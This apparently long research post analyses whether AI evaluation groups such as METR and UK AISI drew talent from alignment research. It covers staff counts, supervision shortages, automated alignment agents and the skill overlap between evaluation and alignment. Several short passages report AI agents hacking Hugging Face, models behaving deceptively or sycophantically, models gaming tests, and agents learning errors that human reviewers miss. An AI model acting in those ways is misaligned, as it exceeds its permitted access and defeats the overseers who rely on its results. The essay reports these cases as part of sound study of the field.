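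The thread also contains an explanation for the shortage of theorists that doesn't involve evaluations. According to one reply, people once expected human-level AI to require a deep theory of intelligence, and hoped the same theory would show how to steer it. Developers got a long way by scaling up models instead, so abstract theory came to look less useful. Another participant thought the Alignment Research Center's theory applied well to language models, but agreed that more incremental work looks increasingly attractive as AI improves and the practical problems get closer to those researchers had always worried about. If they are right, some theorists would have moved to experiments on current models even if METR had never existed.

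The biggest loss of theorists in the September data fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the opportunity-cost argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, had ten people working on agent foundations, nearly as many as all the theorists left in the count. The compiler marked that work as closed in 2024 and listed the institute as a non-technical advocacy group with five people. Some of the ten may have joined evaluation groups, but the institute did not drop the work to do evaluations.

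### Why a growing share need not mean displacement

None of these counts measures how many researchers evaluations drew away from alignment. Between 2022 and September 2025, the specialist evaluation groups grew from Barnes's small team to 16% of the field, but the rest of the field also grew, from about 300 people to 520.

The head counts don't measure how many of the 100 evaluators would otherwise have joined alignment teams. Some or all may have been newcomers to the field, including people drawn in by funders' calls for evaluation proposals. The counts do set an upper limit, since these three groups cannot have taken more people from alignment than the 100 they employed at the time of the count, plus any who had already left.

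In the invented low and high cases given earlier, each evaluator-year displaces 0.10 and 0.72 average researcher-years of alignment work, respectively. At those rates, 100 evaluators would displace the work of 10 to 72 average researchers a year, equivalent to 2% to 14% of the 520 people outside the evaluation groups. The proportional loss to alignment would be larger, because many of the 520 do not work on it. On Nguyen and Barnett's narrow definition, even the low figure would be serious if the people lost were theorists.

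The field's growth is weak evidence against the higher figures. The compiler of the 2022 estimate also fitted a curve to the field's earlier growth, which projected 484 technical researchers in 2025. The actual number was well above that, even without the three evaluation groups. If evaluations had drawn a large share of researchers away from the rest of the field, one might have expected the rest to fall below its old trend.

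The growth in the rest of the field is fairly weak evidence that evaluations did not draw researchers away from it. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and made far more people interested in AI risk, so the rest of the field might have grown even faster without evaluation groups. The 2025 list is also probably more complete than the 2022 list, which would make the growth look larger than it was.

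A rising share of trainees working on evaluations is much better evidence of displacement when the number of places is fixed. MATS was short of money in winter 2023–24 and had to ration trainees among its mentors, so a trainee assigned to an evaluation mentor was unavailable to an interpretability or theory mentor. But MATS grew from 60 trainees in summer 2023 to 120 in summer 2026. If a third had worked on evaluations in both summers, the number of evaluators would have doubled from 20 to 40, and so would the number working on everything else, from 40 to 80.

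A falling share would not be reassuring either. If the field doubled again while the evaluation groups stayed at 100 people, their share would drop to 8%, but any interpretability researchers among those 100 would still not be working on interpretability.

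## Who staffed the evaluation groups, and what would they have done otherwise?

The most detailed public evidence about who joined an evaluation group comes from an argument over METR's staff in the comments on Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's rewritten safety policy. Replying to Habryka's claim about talent allocation, Barnes wrote that METR had not used up much of the community's experienced technical talent. She thought only two or three of its employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before joining. She said she keeps track of this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

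### The argument about METR's staff

A critic went through METR's staff list and recognised about half the names. These people had spent four to eight years working on AI safety projects or looking for them. The critic named 14 and thought they would probably be on "another related project" if METR didn't exist.

The 14 all knew the same community but otherwise had little in common. Barnes had been an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Two others had studied for doctorates at a Berkeley centre for AI safety, and three had been grantmakers. Several had done summer fellowships or internships at safety institutes. One was a student who had helped run a university AI safety group, and another had been chief of staff at a large funder.

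Barnes responded to each of the 14 names. She had already been counting two of them, and she allowed the critic to count her as well, although she did not consider herself or one of the other two a central example of a technical safety researcher. Two more were doubtful. One was a grantmaker, whom she agreed it was reasonable to count, and the other had held a research post that may not have been full-time. She rejected the remaining nine. METR had hired one of them partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science and another straight after an undergraduate degree. Others had never held a full-time safety job, or had done work that she did not consider technical.

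She then added someone the critic had missed, who she thought was the clearest example. She also said that more than one of the people discussed had given up unusually little to join METR, for personal reasons comparable to poor health or being tied to one place.

Barnes's answers give a total of four to six, so two or three was too low even by her own standard. She edited her comment to narrow the claim and called the earlier wording an overstatement, and the critic agreed. Barnes still thought METR had done little to reduce the supply of technical safety researchers.

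METR had a staff of 35 in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview with Barnes.

| Who counts as drawn from AI safety | People | Share of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes's first estimate | 2–3 | 6–9% |
| Barnes's name-by-name answers | 4–6 | 11–17% |
| The critic's list plus the missing person, without grantmakers and non-technical staff | 10 | 29% |
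| The critic's whole list plus the missing person | 15 | 43% |

The last row is too high to use for *s*, the share of evaluators who would otherwise have done alignment research. A grantmaker's "related project" would probably have been more grantmaking. Even the 29% holds only if all ten technical people would have found alignment jobs. The share would rise if more of the unfamiliar names turned out to have a safety background, as the critic expected. Still, METR's share at the time of this exchange looks much closer to the invented low case (0.2) than to the high one (0.8).

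### Last job and next-best option

Barnes counted people by their last job, which anyone can check against a CV. The critic guessed what each person would have done otherwise, which is what matters for the opportunity-cost argument but can't be looked up.

The main weakness of counting last jobs is that it misses people at the start of their careers. If METR hired every promising graduate just before they took a first job in alignment, Barnes's count would stay at zero while alignment teams ran out of recruits.

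METR may have drawn a few people away from alignment research when it was still ARC Evals. Elizabeth Barnes wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that its biggest source of hires was Redwood Research, a non-profit that does alignment research. Three employees and two people on work trials had come through Redwood's community building, which included a machine-learning course for people interested in alignment and an interpretability research programme. Some of them may never have held a full-time safety job, but people who sign up for such a course are more likely than most to go into alignment research.

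The critic's approach errs in the other direction, because long membership of the AI safety community is decent evidence that a person wanted to do alignment research but weak evidence that they would have done it well, or at all. Someone who has spent five years around AI safety "seeking projects" may have done so because no alignment team would hire them.

The two measures can give very different results for the same person. Suppose METR hires a doctoral student two years before the end of the degree, and the student stays for four years. By the last-job measure, alignment loses nothing. But if the student would have joined an alignment team after graduating, alignment loses the student's last two years at METR. If the student would have become an ordinary software engineer, the last-job measure happens to give the right answer.

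When an alignment researcher moves to an evaluation group for four years, alignment loses four years of work only if the researcher would otherwise have stayed that long. People often change jobs because they have lost faith in what they were doing. If the researcher would have left alignment within a year anyway, alignment lost at most a year of work, and the rest of the time would have gone to whatever the researcher did next.

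When an evaluation group hired a grantmaker, both measures may suggest that alignment lost nothing, because the person's last job was not research and their next one probably wouldn't have been either. The forgone grantmaking belongs in *w*, the value of other useful work, but it could still matter a lot to alignment. If the grantmaker would have found two good theorists that no other funder would support, the field loses more from that hire than from most technical hires. The loss is close to zero if a colleague makes the same grants.

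Barnes's figures also leave out replacements. She was asked whom METR had hired away, and neither she nor the critic tried to find out who had filled the vacancies.

### Hiring against the AI companies

Both sides mostly considered whether METR's staff would otherwise have worked elsewhere in the AI safety community. But in a fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who "might otherwise work at frontier AI labs", and so competes directly with the AI companies. This is partly because METR checks companies' arguments that their models are safe. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models and built the safeguards, so METR wants people who follow the latest safety research closely.

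Its pay is consistent with this. 金融界 reported that its top advertised salary in August 2026 was $503,000, far more than a non-profit would need to offer if it competed for staff only with universities and other non-profits.

The loss to alignment then depends on which job the person would have taken at the company. If they would have joined its alignment team, alignment loses a researcher. If they would have run similar tests on the company's own evaluation team, alignment doesn't lose a researcher, and the results may be more independent. If they would have helped make models more capable, the move might be a gain, at least for those who think AI is advancing too fast. In that case *w* would be negative, which lowers how valuable a year of evaluation must be to be worthwhile.

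One researcher left METR for OpenAI in 2026, after about 1.7 years, to measure and model recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The researcher would have turned down company offers for many other roles, and advised the average research engineer who wants to do good to choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Several people objected strongly. They argued that a detailed model of what drives self-improvement would mainly help OpenAI to achieve it, and one thought the work might be worse than contributing to self-improvement directly. The researcher hoped to inform the public, but conceded that the job could easily do more harm than good if the team published nothing meaningful within four to six months. If the objectors are right, the researcher's time at METR prevented harm for as long as it kept them out of a job like that.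 This is only one case, though, and the researcher might have been reluctant to leave METR earlier.

### METR's later recruits

Barnes's count is out of date. By November 2026, METR listed at least three technical staff who had previously held prominent full-time jobs in technical safety research and whom neither side had mentioned in the exchange. Her first estimate for the entire organisation was at most three.

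One of them, Joe Benton, had been on Anthropic's safety team. Another, Josh Engels, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on stress-testing alignment, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Before that he had been a doctoral student in mechanistic interpretability. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) described both departures as moves into independent safety research by people worried about increasingly capable systems.

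The third was Ryan Greenblatt, whose LessWrong profile, ryan_greenblatt, lists him as chief scientist at Redwood Research. He had worked with METR before joining its staff. In summer 2026 METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's report, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), described Greenblatt as a Redwood employee on contract who worked at OpenAI's offices with two METR staff over a total of six days. An arrangement like that takes a researcher away from alignment work for days or weeks rather than years.

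If we judge researchers by their last job, these three are the best evidence so far for the critics' argument. Alignment teams want to keep people like someone leading research at Redwood or someone testing alignment at Google DeepMind. But METR hired them after it had broadened its work beyond measuring capabilities. A safety researcher who joins to study how to detect and contain unintended actions by AI agents may have changed employer without changing field very much, and may never run a dangerous capability evaluation.

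Benton's next-best option is also unclear. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Benton was pessimistic about finding the political will for restraint while an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. METR offered a way to show that independent checks are possible.

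With those views, Benton might have left Anthropic even if METR had not existed, perhaps for a campaign group or another non-profit, or might have stayed for lack of a better place to go. The stated reasons make it more likely that Anthropic's safety team would have lost Benton eventually, but they don't show how much METR's offer reduced alignment research.

### Government institutes and Apollo

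Critics probably have more reason to regret losing Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, than any other single theorist. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body whose work included testing advanced models. Judged by his last job, he moved straight from alignment theory to an organisation that does evaluations. METR's critic gave his departure from theory as one reason for no longer believing that technical talent is much more important than other kinds.

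The alignment work that Christiano gave up could easily have been worth more than the work of several ordinary hires. Theory had about a dozen people in the September 2025 count, and few of them could have replaced Christiano, who founded one of its main research programmes. But ARC Evals had started inside his organisation, so he was interested in evaluations well before 2024. Without the government job, he might have divided his time between theory and evaluations, or gone into another kind of policy work.

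Geoffrey Irving's career is better documented, and it shows how hard it is to know what someone would have done otherwise, even when they explain their decision. Irving had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started as a research director at UK AISI the following April.

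Irving said he joined AISI because alignment research was going too slowly. He told TIME that "in the absence of sufficient progress, I need to work on coordination instead", meaning efforts to get companies and governments to act together. In *Why I joined AISI*, he also called coordination important and short of resources, and encouraged other technical people to consider similar jobs.

Taken at face value, this means Irving had decided to leave alignment research before choosing where to go. Without UK AISI, he would have left anyway and looked for other coordination work. But people form plans around the jobs available, and a senior researcher is more likely to decide to work on coordination when a government offers a post with a research budget and access to ministers. Without that offer, Irving might have been just as frustrated but stayed at DeepMind.

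Irving has since left UK AISI for family reasons and returned to alignment as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligent AI, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. He spent about two years at the institute, where some researchers work on alignment, so that time was not wholly lost to the field. Counting him as a permanent loss in 2024 would have been a mistake, although two years is a long time if dangerous AI is close.

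Other people at UK AISI would probably have done something other than alignment research. In an early progress report, the institute celebrated Jade Leung's arrival from OpenAI alongside Irving's. Both came from leading AI companies, but Leung's background was in governance. If the institute had not hired her, she would most likely have worked on AI policy.

Tom Reed, the podcast host who interviewed Irving, mostly worked on testing models before their release while at UK AISI. He then went to GovAI, an AI policy think tank, and from there to 80,000 Hours. That path suggests he might have ended up in policy or communications even without the institute, though working in government may have given him his interest in those fields.

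The September 2025 count lists Apollo Research under "evals", which is misleading because Apollo also had an interpretability team. Several members of that team left for Goodfire, an interpretability company. They were already doing alignment research, as defined here, while at Apollo, so working there did not take them away from it. Their move to Goodfire did not necessarily increase the total amount of interpretability research.

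Whether the move to Goodfire was good for alignment depends on one's view of Goodfire. The ControlAI adviser who wants to move resources away from evaluations said Goodfire uses interpretability to make AI more capable. A defender replied that this is only part of Goodfire's work and an unfair description of the whole. If the adviser is right, these researchers may have been more useful to alignment when an evaluation group was paying them.

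### AI companies as a rival destination

AI companies are a much bigger draw than METR for the best alignment researchers. Barnes made this comparison herself, naming from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on technical safety before they joined. Twenty-one had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked full-time on safety in universities or non-profits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of them, and thought there were probably about 30 more uncertain or less central cases. Her earlier answers about METR had given a count of four to six.

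One commenter agreed with her. They thought METR had not significantly reduced the availability of technical safety researchers, but that Anthropic had a "massive" negative effect on it. They thought Google DeepMind's effect was moderate, and partly offset by the number of people who prefer to live in London.

But a researcher can become unavailable to other employers without any less alignment research getting done. Many of the people Barnes named went on doing safety research at Anthropic. One researcher who left Redwood for an Anthropic safety team planned to continue work that had partly started at Redwood, and expected it to go better at Anthropic, so the move may not have reduced alignment research at all. Similarly, the 21 who came from other companies' safety teams mostly moved alignment work from one company to another. The clearest losses are people who came to do safety research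 and then drifted into making models more capable, but Barnes didn't say how many of the 30 had done so.

Even if Anthropic hired far more safety researchers than METR, METR could still have displaced more alignment research per hire. But for METR to have displaced more in total, the difference per hire would have to be large. Even if all six people in METR's upper figure gave up alignment work entirely, Anthropic would match that loss if one in five of its 30 did the same.

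The comparison did not persuade METR's critic, who thought many of the people on METR's list had much more potential to do good than most of those Barnes had named at Anthropic. That objection had little to do with research. Habryka had not meant to limit his claim to technical researchers either, since he thought people with entrepreneurial or communication skills were scarcer and more valuable. If he was right, more would have been lost when METR recruited grantmakers and organisers than when it recruited engineers, but the loss would have been mostly to advocacy and to building new organisations.

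Habryka agreed that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, and ranked METR and Apollo next after the AI companies among the places people had gone to work. Someone pointed out that UK AISI was a lot larger than either, and in the September 2025 count its 50 people equalled METR and Apollo combined. Habryka also noted that many people had joined the companies themselves to work on if-then commitments, and guessed that they were now very unlikely to leave. A count of evaluation groups omits these people, though they should be included in any account of how many researchers the evaluation strategy drew away from other work.

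Another forum comment claimed that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies. But in the September 2025 count, only 85 of 620 people, or 14%, worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For those 85 to make up half the field's talent, each would have to count for about six people elsewhere, on average.

A gap that large seems unlikely as an average, but the companies' true numbers are probably well above 85. The count included 40 people at Anthropic, while Barnes could name 30 experienced ones from memory. If the companies had 300 safety researchers and everyone else had 535, each company researcher would need to count for only about 1.8 others. That would make the claim fairly plausible, though it would still rest on one person's judgement of who is talented.

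The commenter worried that so much of the field is exposed to the companies' incentives, which they thought had influenced the general view of how hard alignment is and how well it is going. Irving wants fewer alignment researchers at the companies for a different reason. He thinks they face diminishing returns there and should consider moving to governments or independent non-profits. If he is right, an evaluator who would otherwise have joined a large company's alignment team gave up less than an average year of alignment research, while one who would have joined a three-person theory group may have given up much more.

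## Which researchers are scarce?

Some alignment researchers are much easier to replace than others. By most accounts, the field has plenty of able beginners and too few experienced people to supervise them. An evaluation group might therefore do less damage to alignment by hiring ten beginners than by hiring one senior researcher.

### Too few supervisors

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a field with many talented juniors and nobody free to train them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and trusted a colleague's recommendation more than credentials or publications.

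John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, called the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 review of published evidence, reached the same conclusion as the interviews, but it relied heavily on MATS's own publications, so it is weak confirmation. The review also reported that research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026. That is three to four times as many people as the September 2025 count found working in the whole technical field.

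The review also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which is the best evidence against the idea that good juniors are plentiful. If mentors left places empty because too few applicants were good enough, an evaluation group that hired a strong junior may have left an alignment mentor with one fewer researcher to supervise. The review suggests that the selection process is partly to blame, since some programmes receive thousands of applications and reviewers can spend very little time on each.

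Supervision hasn't always been the tightest limit, either. In winter 2023–24, MATS was limited more by money. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had the capacity to grow but internal limits on head count prevented it. When someone leaves an organisation like that, it can at least give the post to someone else.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS had done a similar study in early 2024, in which yams, Jones and colleagues used 31 interviews to check a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. They found the claim only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight.

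They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, start new lines of work, usually by linking theory to experiments. Iterators, such as Neel Nanda, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers can do useful research, but do the most good by managing people and projects.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | Could organisations hire them from outside AI safety? (2024 view) |
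|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Low at most organisations | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years | Almost never |
| Iterators | Highest at AI companies and small organisations | Still high, but expected to fall as AI takes over routine experiments | Yes, but often after six months or more of training |
| Amplifiers | Highest at organisations with 10–30 staff | Growing | Yes, often with little AI safety background |

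These forecasts deserve some caution. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how demand would change, and MATS did not formally check how accurate that study had been before publishing the next one.

Low demand for Connectors also doesn't mean that the field had enough of them. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea and then hire others to pursue it. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they needed was "a bit like asking a company how many CEOs they want". If a Connector joins a government institute instead of founding a research group, no employer will report a vacancy as a result.

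Writing test tasks and running models through them looks mostly like Iterator work. If so, the evaluation groups that hired in 2023 and 2024 were competing for the researchers that alignment teams most wanted, which supports the critics' argument. But the shortage of Iterators was partly due to a shortage of managers. One of the 2024 study's authors commented that interviewees would ask for about 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The author thought each research agenda could probably use more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money.

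### What each departure costs

Suppose a senior alignment researcher supervises four juniors. In this example, which uses invented numbers, output is measured in years of an average alignment researcher's work. The senior produces 0.5 a year while supervising, and each junior also produces 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Five juniors without a supervisor produce 0.1 each, or 0.5 in total. The supervised team produces five times as much with the same number of people.

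| Who takes an evaluation job | What happens in alignment | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| A junior who found no alignment place and would have left the field | Nothing changes | 0 |
| An unsupervised junior | Nobody takes over the work | 0.1 |
| A supervised junior | An unsupervised junior takes the place | 0.1 |
| The senior | The four juniors carry on alone | 2.1 |
| The senior | A manager from outside the field keeps each junior's output at 0.4 | 0.9 |

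In the fourth row, the senior leaves and the team's alignment output falls from 2.5 to 0.4, which is what the juniors produce alone. This loss of 2.1 equals the loss from 21 juniors leaving. An outside manager can prevent more than half of it, but can't replace the senior's own research.

The 2024 author estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, which is similar to the example, where the senior is worth about four supervised juniors. The author reasoned that a manager lets the organisation take on five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of their output. The estimate applies only if the organisation could not have hired those people otherwise.

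This makes a head count like the one for METR hard to interpret. Barnes's answers implied that METR had drawn at most six people from technical safety work. If it drew six, and one was a senior like this while the other five were unsupervised juniors, alignment lost 2.6 researcher-years per year. If four of the six were seniors, it lost 8.6. The displacement formula therefore needs separate values of *q* and *b* for seniors and juniors, since *b*, the share of lost output that replacements restore, could be close to 1 for juniors and close to 0 for seniors.

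Senior researchers who leave alignment for an evaluation group often continue supervising there, so junior positions move with them. Graduates who would have started in alignment then start in evaluations instead. Counting the evaluation researchers whose previous job was in alignment misses these graduates, because they never had an alignment job.

It can also be hard to tell which row of the table applies to a researcher. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed in 2025 found three-month fellowships too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. A recent graduate who joins METR might be one of hundreds with similar skills, or might be someone who would otherwise have been leading an alignment team three years later.

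### The case that the scarce skill isn't technical

Some people think the field's worst shortage is of founders, organisers and communicators. Asya Bergal works on "capacity building" (bringing people into the field and helping them become useful) at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Bergal (2026) argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that many of the marginal hires at METR, Apollo and UK AISI could found or help lead a top capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. The people best suited to this are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, or good at operations or communication.

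Bergal's main evidence is that such programmes change careers. In a 2023 survey of people doing or likely to do important work on catastrophic risks, 60% listed a programme or organisation funded by her team as one of the four biggest influences on their career path. That is decent evidence that the programmes matter, though it comes from their funder and from people who stayed on that path. She concedes that she has no rigorous way to compare the programmes' value with that of research.

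Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of these hires could do what she had in mind, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours also calls the work badly neglected, because many qualified people do research or policy work directly instead.

Bergal's list of employers includes Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams, so her complaint applies to alignment research as much as to evaluations. If she is right, moving an evaluator with these skills to an alignment team would not solve the problem she describes. In the formula, an evaluator who would otherwise have founded a programme that adds five researcher-years of alignment work a year has an *s* of zero but a *w* (other useful work forgone) of about five.

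The supervision bottleneck makes it harder to reach a *w* that large. If each unsupervised junior adds 0.1 researcher-years, a programme would need to bring in 50 of them to add five. Bringing in people who can supervise would help far more. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, called recruiting Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of building the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 post, drew partly on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were already making serious efforts to move into the field.

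The evidence for non-technical shortages is uneven. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data showing that the field has too few founders. The evidence for a shortage of grantmakers is stronger. The review cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants worldwide, with teams so busy that they leave promising opportunities unfunded. The three former grantmakers on METR's staff equal 5–10% of that number.

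*The current bottleneck is political will*, another 2026 post, presents a political version of this view. It argues that companies already know many useful safety measures but fail to adopt them because of competition. It cites Ryan Greenblatt's tentative guess that the chance of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% under roughly current efforts to about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Part of that improvement would come from giving researchers time to apply technical safety work, so even on this view somebody has to do that work.

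### AI systems that do alignment research

The 2025 interviewees expected AI to take over much of the Iterators' work within a few years. By the following summer, AI was already doing some of that work very well.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one alignment problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. After another five days, Claude had closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers then tried one of Claude's best methods on a production model but found no clear improvement.

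A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether experienced researchers' ideas still helped. Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, were asked to spend up to eight hours devising their own methods. They proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

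The contest favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans couldn't. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. But when the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, the two sets did about equally well. That is evidence against the MATS interviewees' expectation that human judgement about what to try would become more valuable, at least for problems like these. In the April study, however, even vague human suggestions had helped a lot by stopping the agents from all pursuing the same few ideas.

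The approach also works on larger models. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

Each of these problems came with a score that the agents could try to raise, and people had to choose it. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to "designing evals". frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, similarly expects that people will still decide which metrics are worth improving and interpret surprising results. This is awkward for critics of evaluation groups, because evaluators are supposed to be good at designing tests that a model can't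 game. If Wen and colleagues are right, alignment teams will increasingly want that skill too, though a good test for deception may require different knowledge from a good test for cyberattacks.

Many alignment questions have no such score. Before releasing a new model, someone has to judge how much its good behaviour in tests reveals about its behaviour elsewhere, and whether several reassuring results rest on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect people to make most of the important judgements of this kind in the early stages of automation. They argue that people are unreliable at these judgements and that AI could make the errors harder to spot, because agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

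Checking the agents' work also takes experts' time. Arcadia Impact found in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, and that researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. Similarly, Teichman's interviewees had noticed that senior software engineers could tell when AI-written code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built programs that someone later had to rewrite.

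The 2026 results therefore suggest that juniors who mainly run experiments are becoming less scarce, while people who can choose the right problems and check the answers are probably becoming scarcer. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the computers it trains models on, and paid their human researchers $150. An alignment team that loses an Iterator to an evaluation group today can hand much of that person's work to agents if someone on the team can supervise them.

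A team that lost an Iterator in 2023 couldn't do that. But if agents can now run the missing experiments in a few days, some of that work was delayed by about three years rather than lost. Losing a Connector is harder to make up for later, because the experiments that person would have thought of may not have occurred to anyone else.

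## Can evaluators and alignment researchers do each other's jobs?

Most people who can build a capability test could probably also do useful work on interpretability or alignment training, because all three depend on running experiments with language models. Alignment theory has much less in common with evaluation. A good engineer at METR might fit into an interpretability team fairly easily but have little to contribute to theoretical work like the diamond-and-camera problem.

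This affects *q*, how much evaluators would have produced in alignment relative to an average alignment researcher. The answer also changes over a career, because someone who has spent three years on evaluations would lose expertise by switching, while a graduate choosing between two first jobs has none to lose.

### What an evaluation project involves

In the 2024 interview with Filan, Barnes suggested a task for testing whether a model could speed up AI research. The model has to make a trained AI system run more efficiently, and it passes if it improves efficiency as much as a top research engineer could in a day.

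The group first has to decide which abilities would make a model dangerous. Barnes thinks it is hard to know in advance which ability is holding models back, so METR starts from whole tasks that resemble the danger and looks for the hard parts later. For bioweapons or cyberattacks, this work needs someone who knows biology or computer security. That person may never have trained a model and might be of little use to an alignment team.

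Building the test environment is mostly software engineering, and many things can go wrong. Barnes described a task that a researcher can complete on a laptop but a model can't complete when its code runs in a data centre, because a website blocks it as a bot. The model then fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. Tasks that need rare expertise are the hardest to build, since the group can't simply hire contractors to try them out. METR was very short of machine-learning researchers in 2024, partly because it needed them to devise, build and test realistic research tasks.

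The group must also get the model's best performance by using better prompts, extra tools or further training. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release, it forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get better performance from the model. The public found fewer ways than METR had expected, but Barnes still couldn't rule out some trick that would make the model far more capable.

She described a way to get firmer evidence. Testers would collect the key decisions in a long task, such as whether to abandon a strategy and start again, and train the model to make them correctly. If the model couldn't learn this even with plenty of examples, it probably couldn't do the whole task. METR worked on this for a while and then moved on. The method requires much the same skills as alignment training, although its aim is to find a model's limits.

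Next, the group needs human experts to attempt the tasks so it can compare the model with them. An Anthropic research engineer who tried one of METR's tasks scored nothing after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. Trying something simple first would have earned some points. Barnes compared this to designing tests for job applicants, where a good candidate can be unlucky or misread a question that seemed clear to the person who wrote it. She had met similar misunderstandings at OpenAI when she ran experiments on debate as an alignment method, so handling them is one skill she carried from alignment research into evaluations.

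Finally, someone has to analyse the results. The model may have succeeded because it had seen a very similar problem before, or failed because of a fault in the task. Even if the score is reliable, the analyst has to work out what it implies about danger in the real world, and ideally make a prediction about the next generation of models. This takes statistics and a good deal of judgement.

Willingness matters as well as ability. Barnes said that making good data sets takes a lot of tedious work organising people and finding silly errors, which most researchers don't want to do. She had seen people make strong claims about what models cannot do based on data sets in which perhaps a fifth of the answers looked wrong. An alignment researcher who could do this work might well hate it and leave. But alignment projects need reliable data too, so a patient evaluator could be more useful to them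 than a cleverer colleague who doesn't check the data.

### The same breakdown for alignment research

Burns and colleagues' 2022 search for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones is a good example of an interpretability project. They paired each question in a large set of yes-or-no questions with "yes" and then with "no", and recorded a language model's internal activity as it read each version. They then trained a small classifier on those recordings, requiring it to give the two versions probabilities that added up to about one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Finally, they compared the classifier's verdicts with the correct answers.

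Much of this would be familiar to an evaluator, because evaluation groups routinely assemble clean questions, run a model on thousands of them and compare scores. Choosing the rule and seeing what could be wrong with it would be less familiar. For example, a model reading a story might keep track of what one character believes. Those beliefs could follow the same rule, so the classifier might find them instead of the truth. Someone has to think of this possibility and design an experiment to exclude it. Evaluators also check whether a good score is misleading, but they can usually do so by reading what the model wrote.

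In an alignment-training project that uses human feedback, evaluators should be good at collecting people's judgements at the start and at checking, at the end, whether the model has improved or has only learned to produce answers that the judges like. They also do some of the kind of training that happens between those steps, but most have probably done much less of it than people who work on it full-time, and a badly chosen setting can ruin an expensive run.

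Theoretical work involves few of these steps. Someone working on the diamond-and-camera problem mostly invents procedures and looks for counterexamples, with no models to run or experts to time. Good evaluators are also suspicious of reassuring results, but experience building tests is little evidence that someone can do the mathematics or invent a new procedure.

| Stage | Capability evaluation | Interpretability | Alignment training | Theory |
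|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Which abilities would be dangerous? | Which internal pattern is worth finding? | Which behaviour should change? | Which cases defeat existing methods? |
| Setting up | Tasks and a scaffold | Questions and recordings of internal activity | Examples and a reward model | A simplified imaginary case |
| Working with the model | Prompts, tools and some training | Small classifiers and other analysis | A lot of training | None |
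| Working with people | Timing experts | Sometimes labelling data | Collecting judgements | Little beyond discussion |
| Checking the result | Was the task broken, or the model lucky? | Could the pattern mean something else? | Has behaviour improved, or only the score? | Is there a counterexample? |

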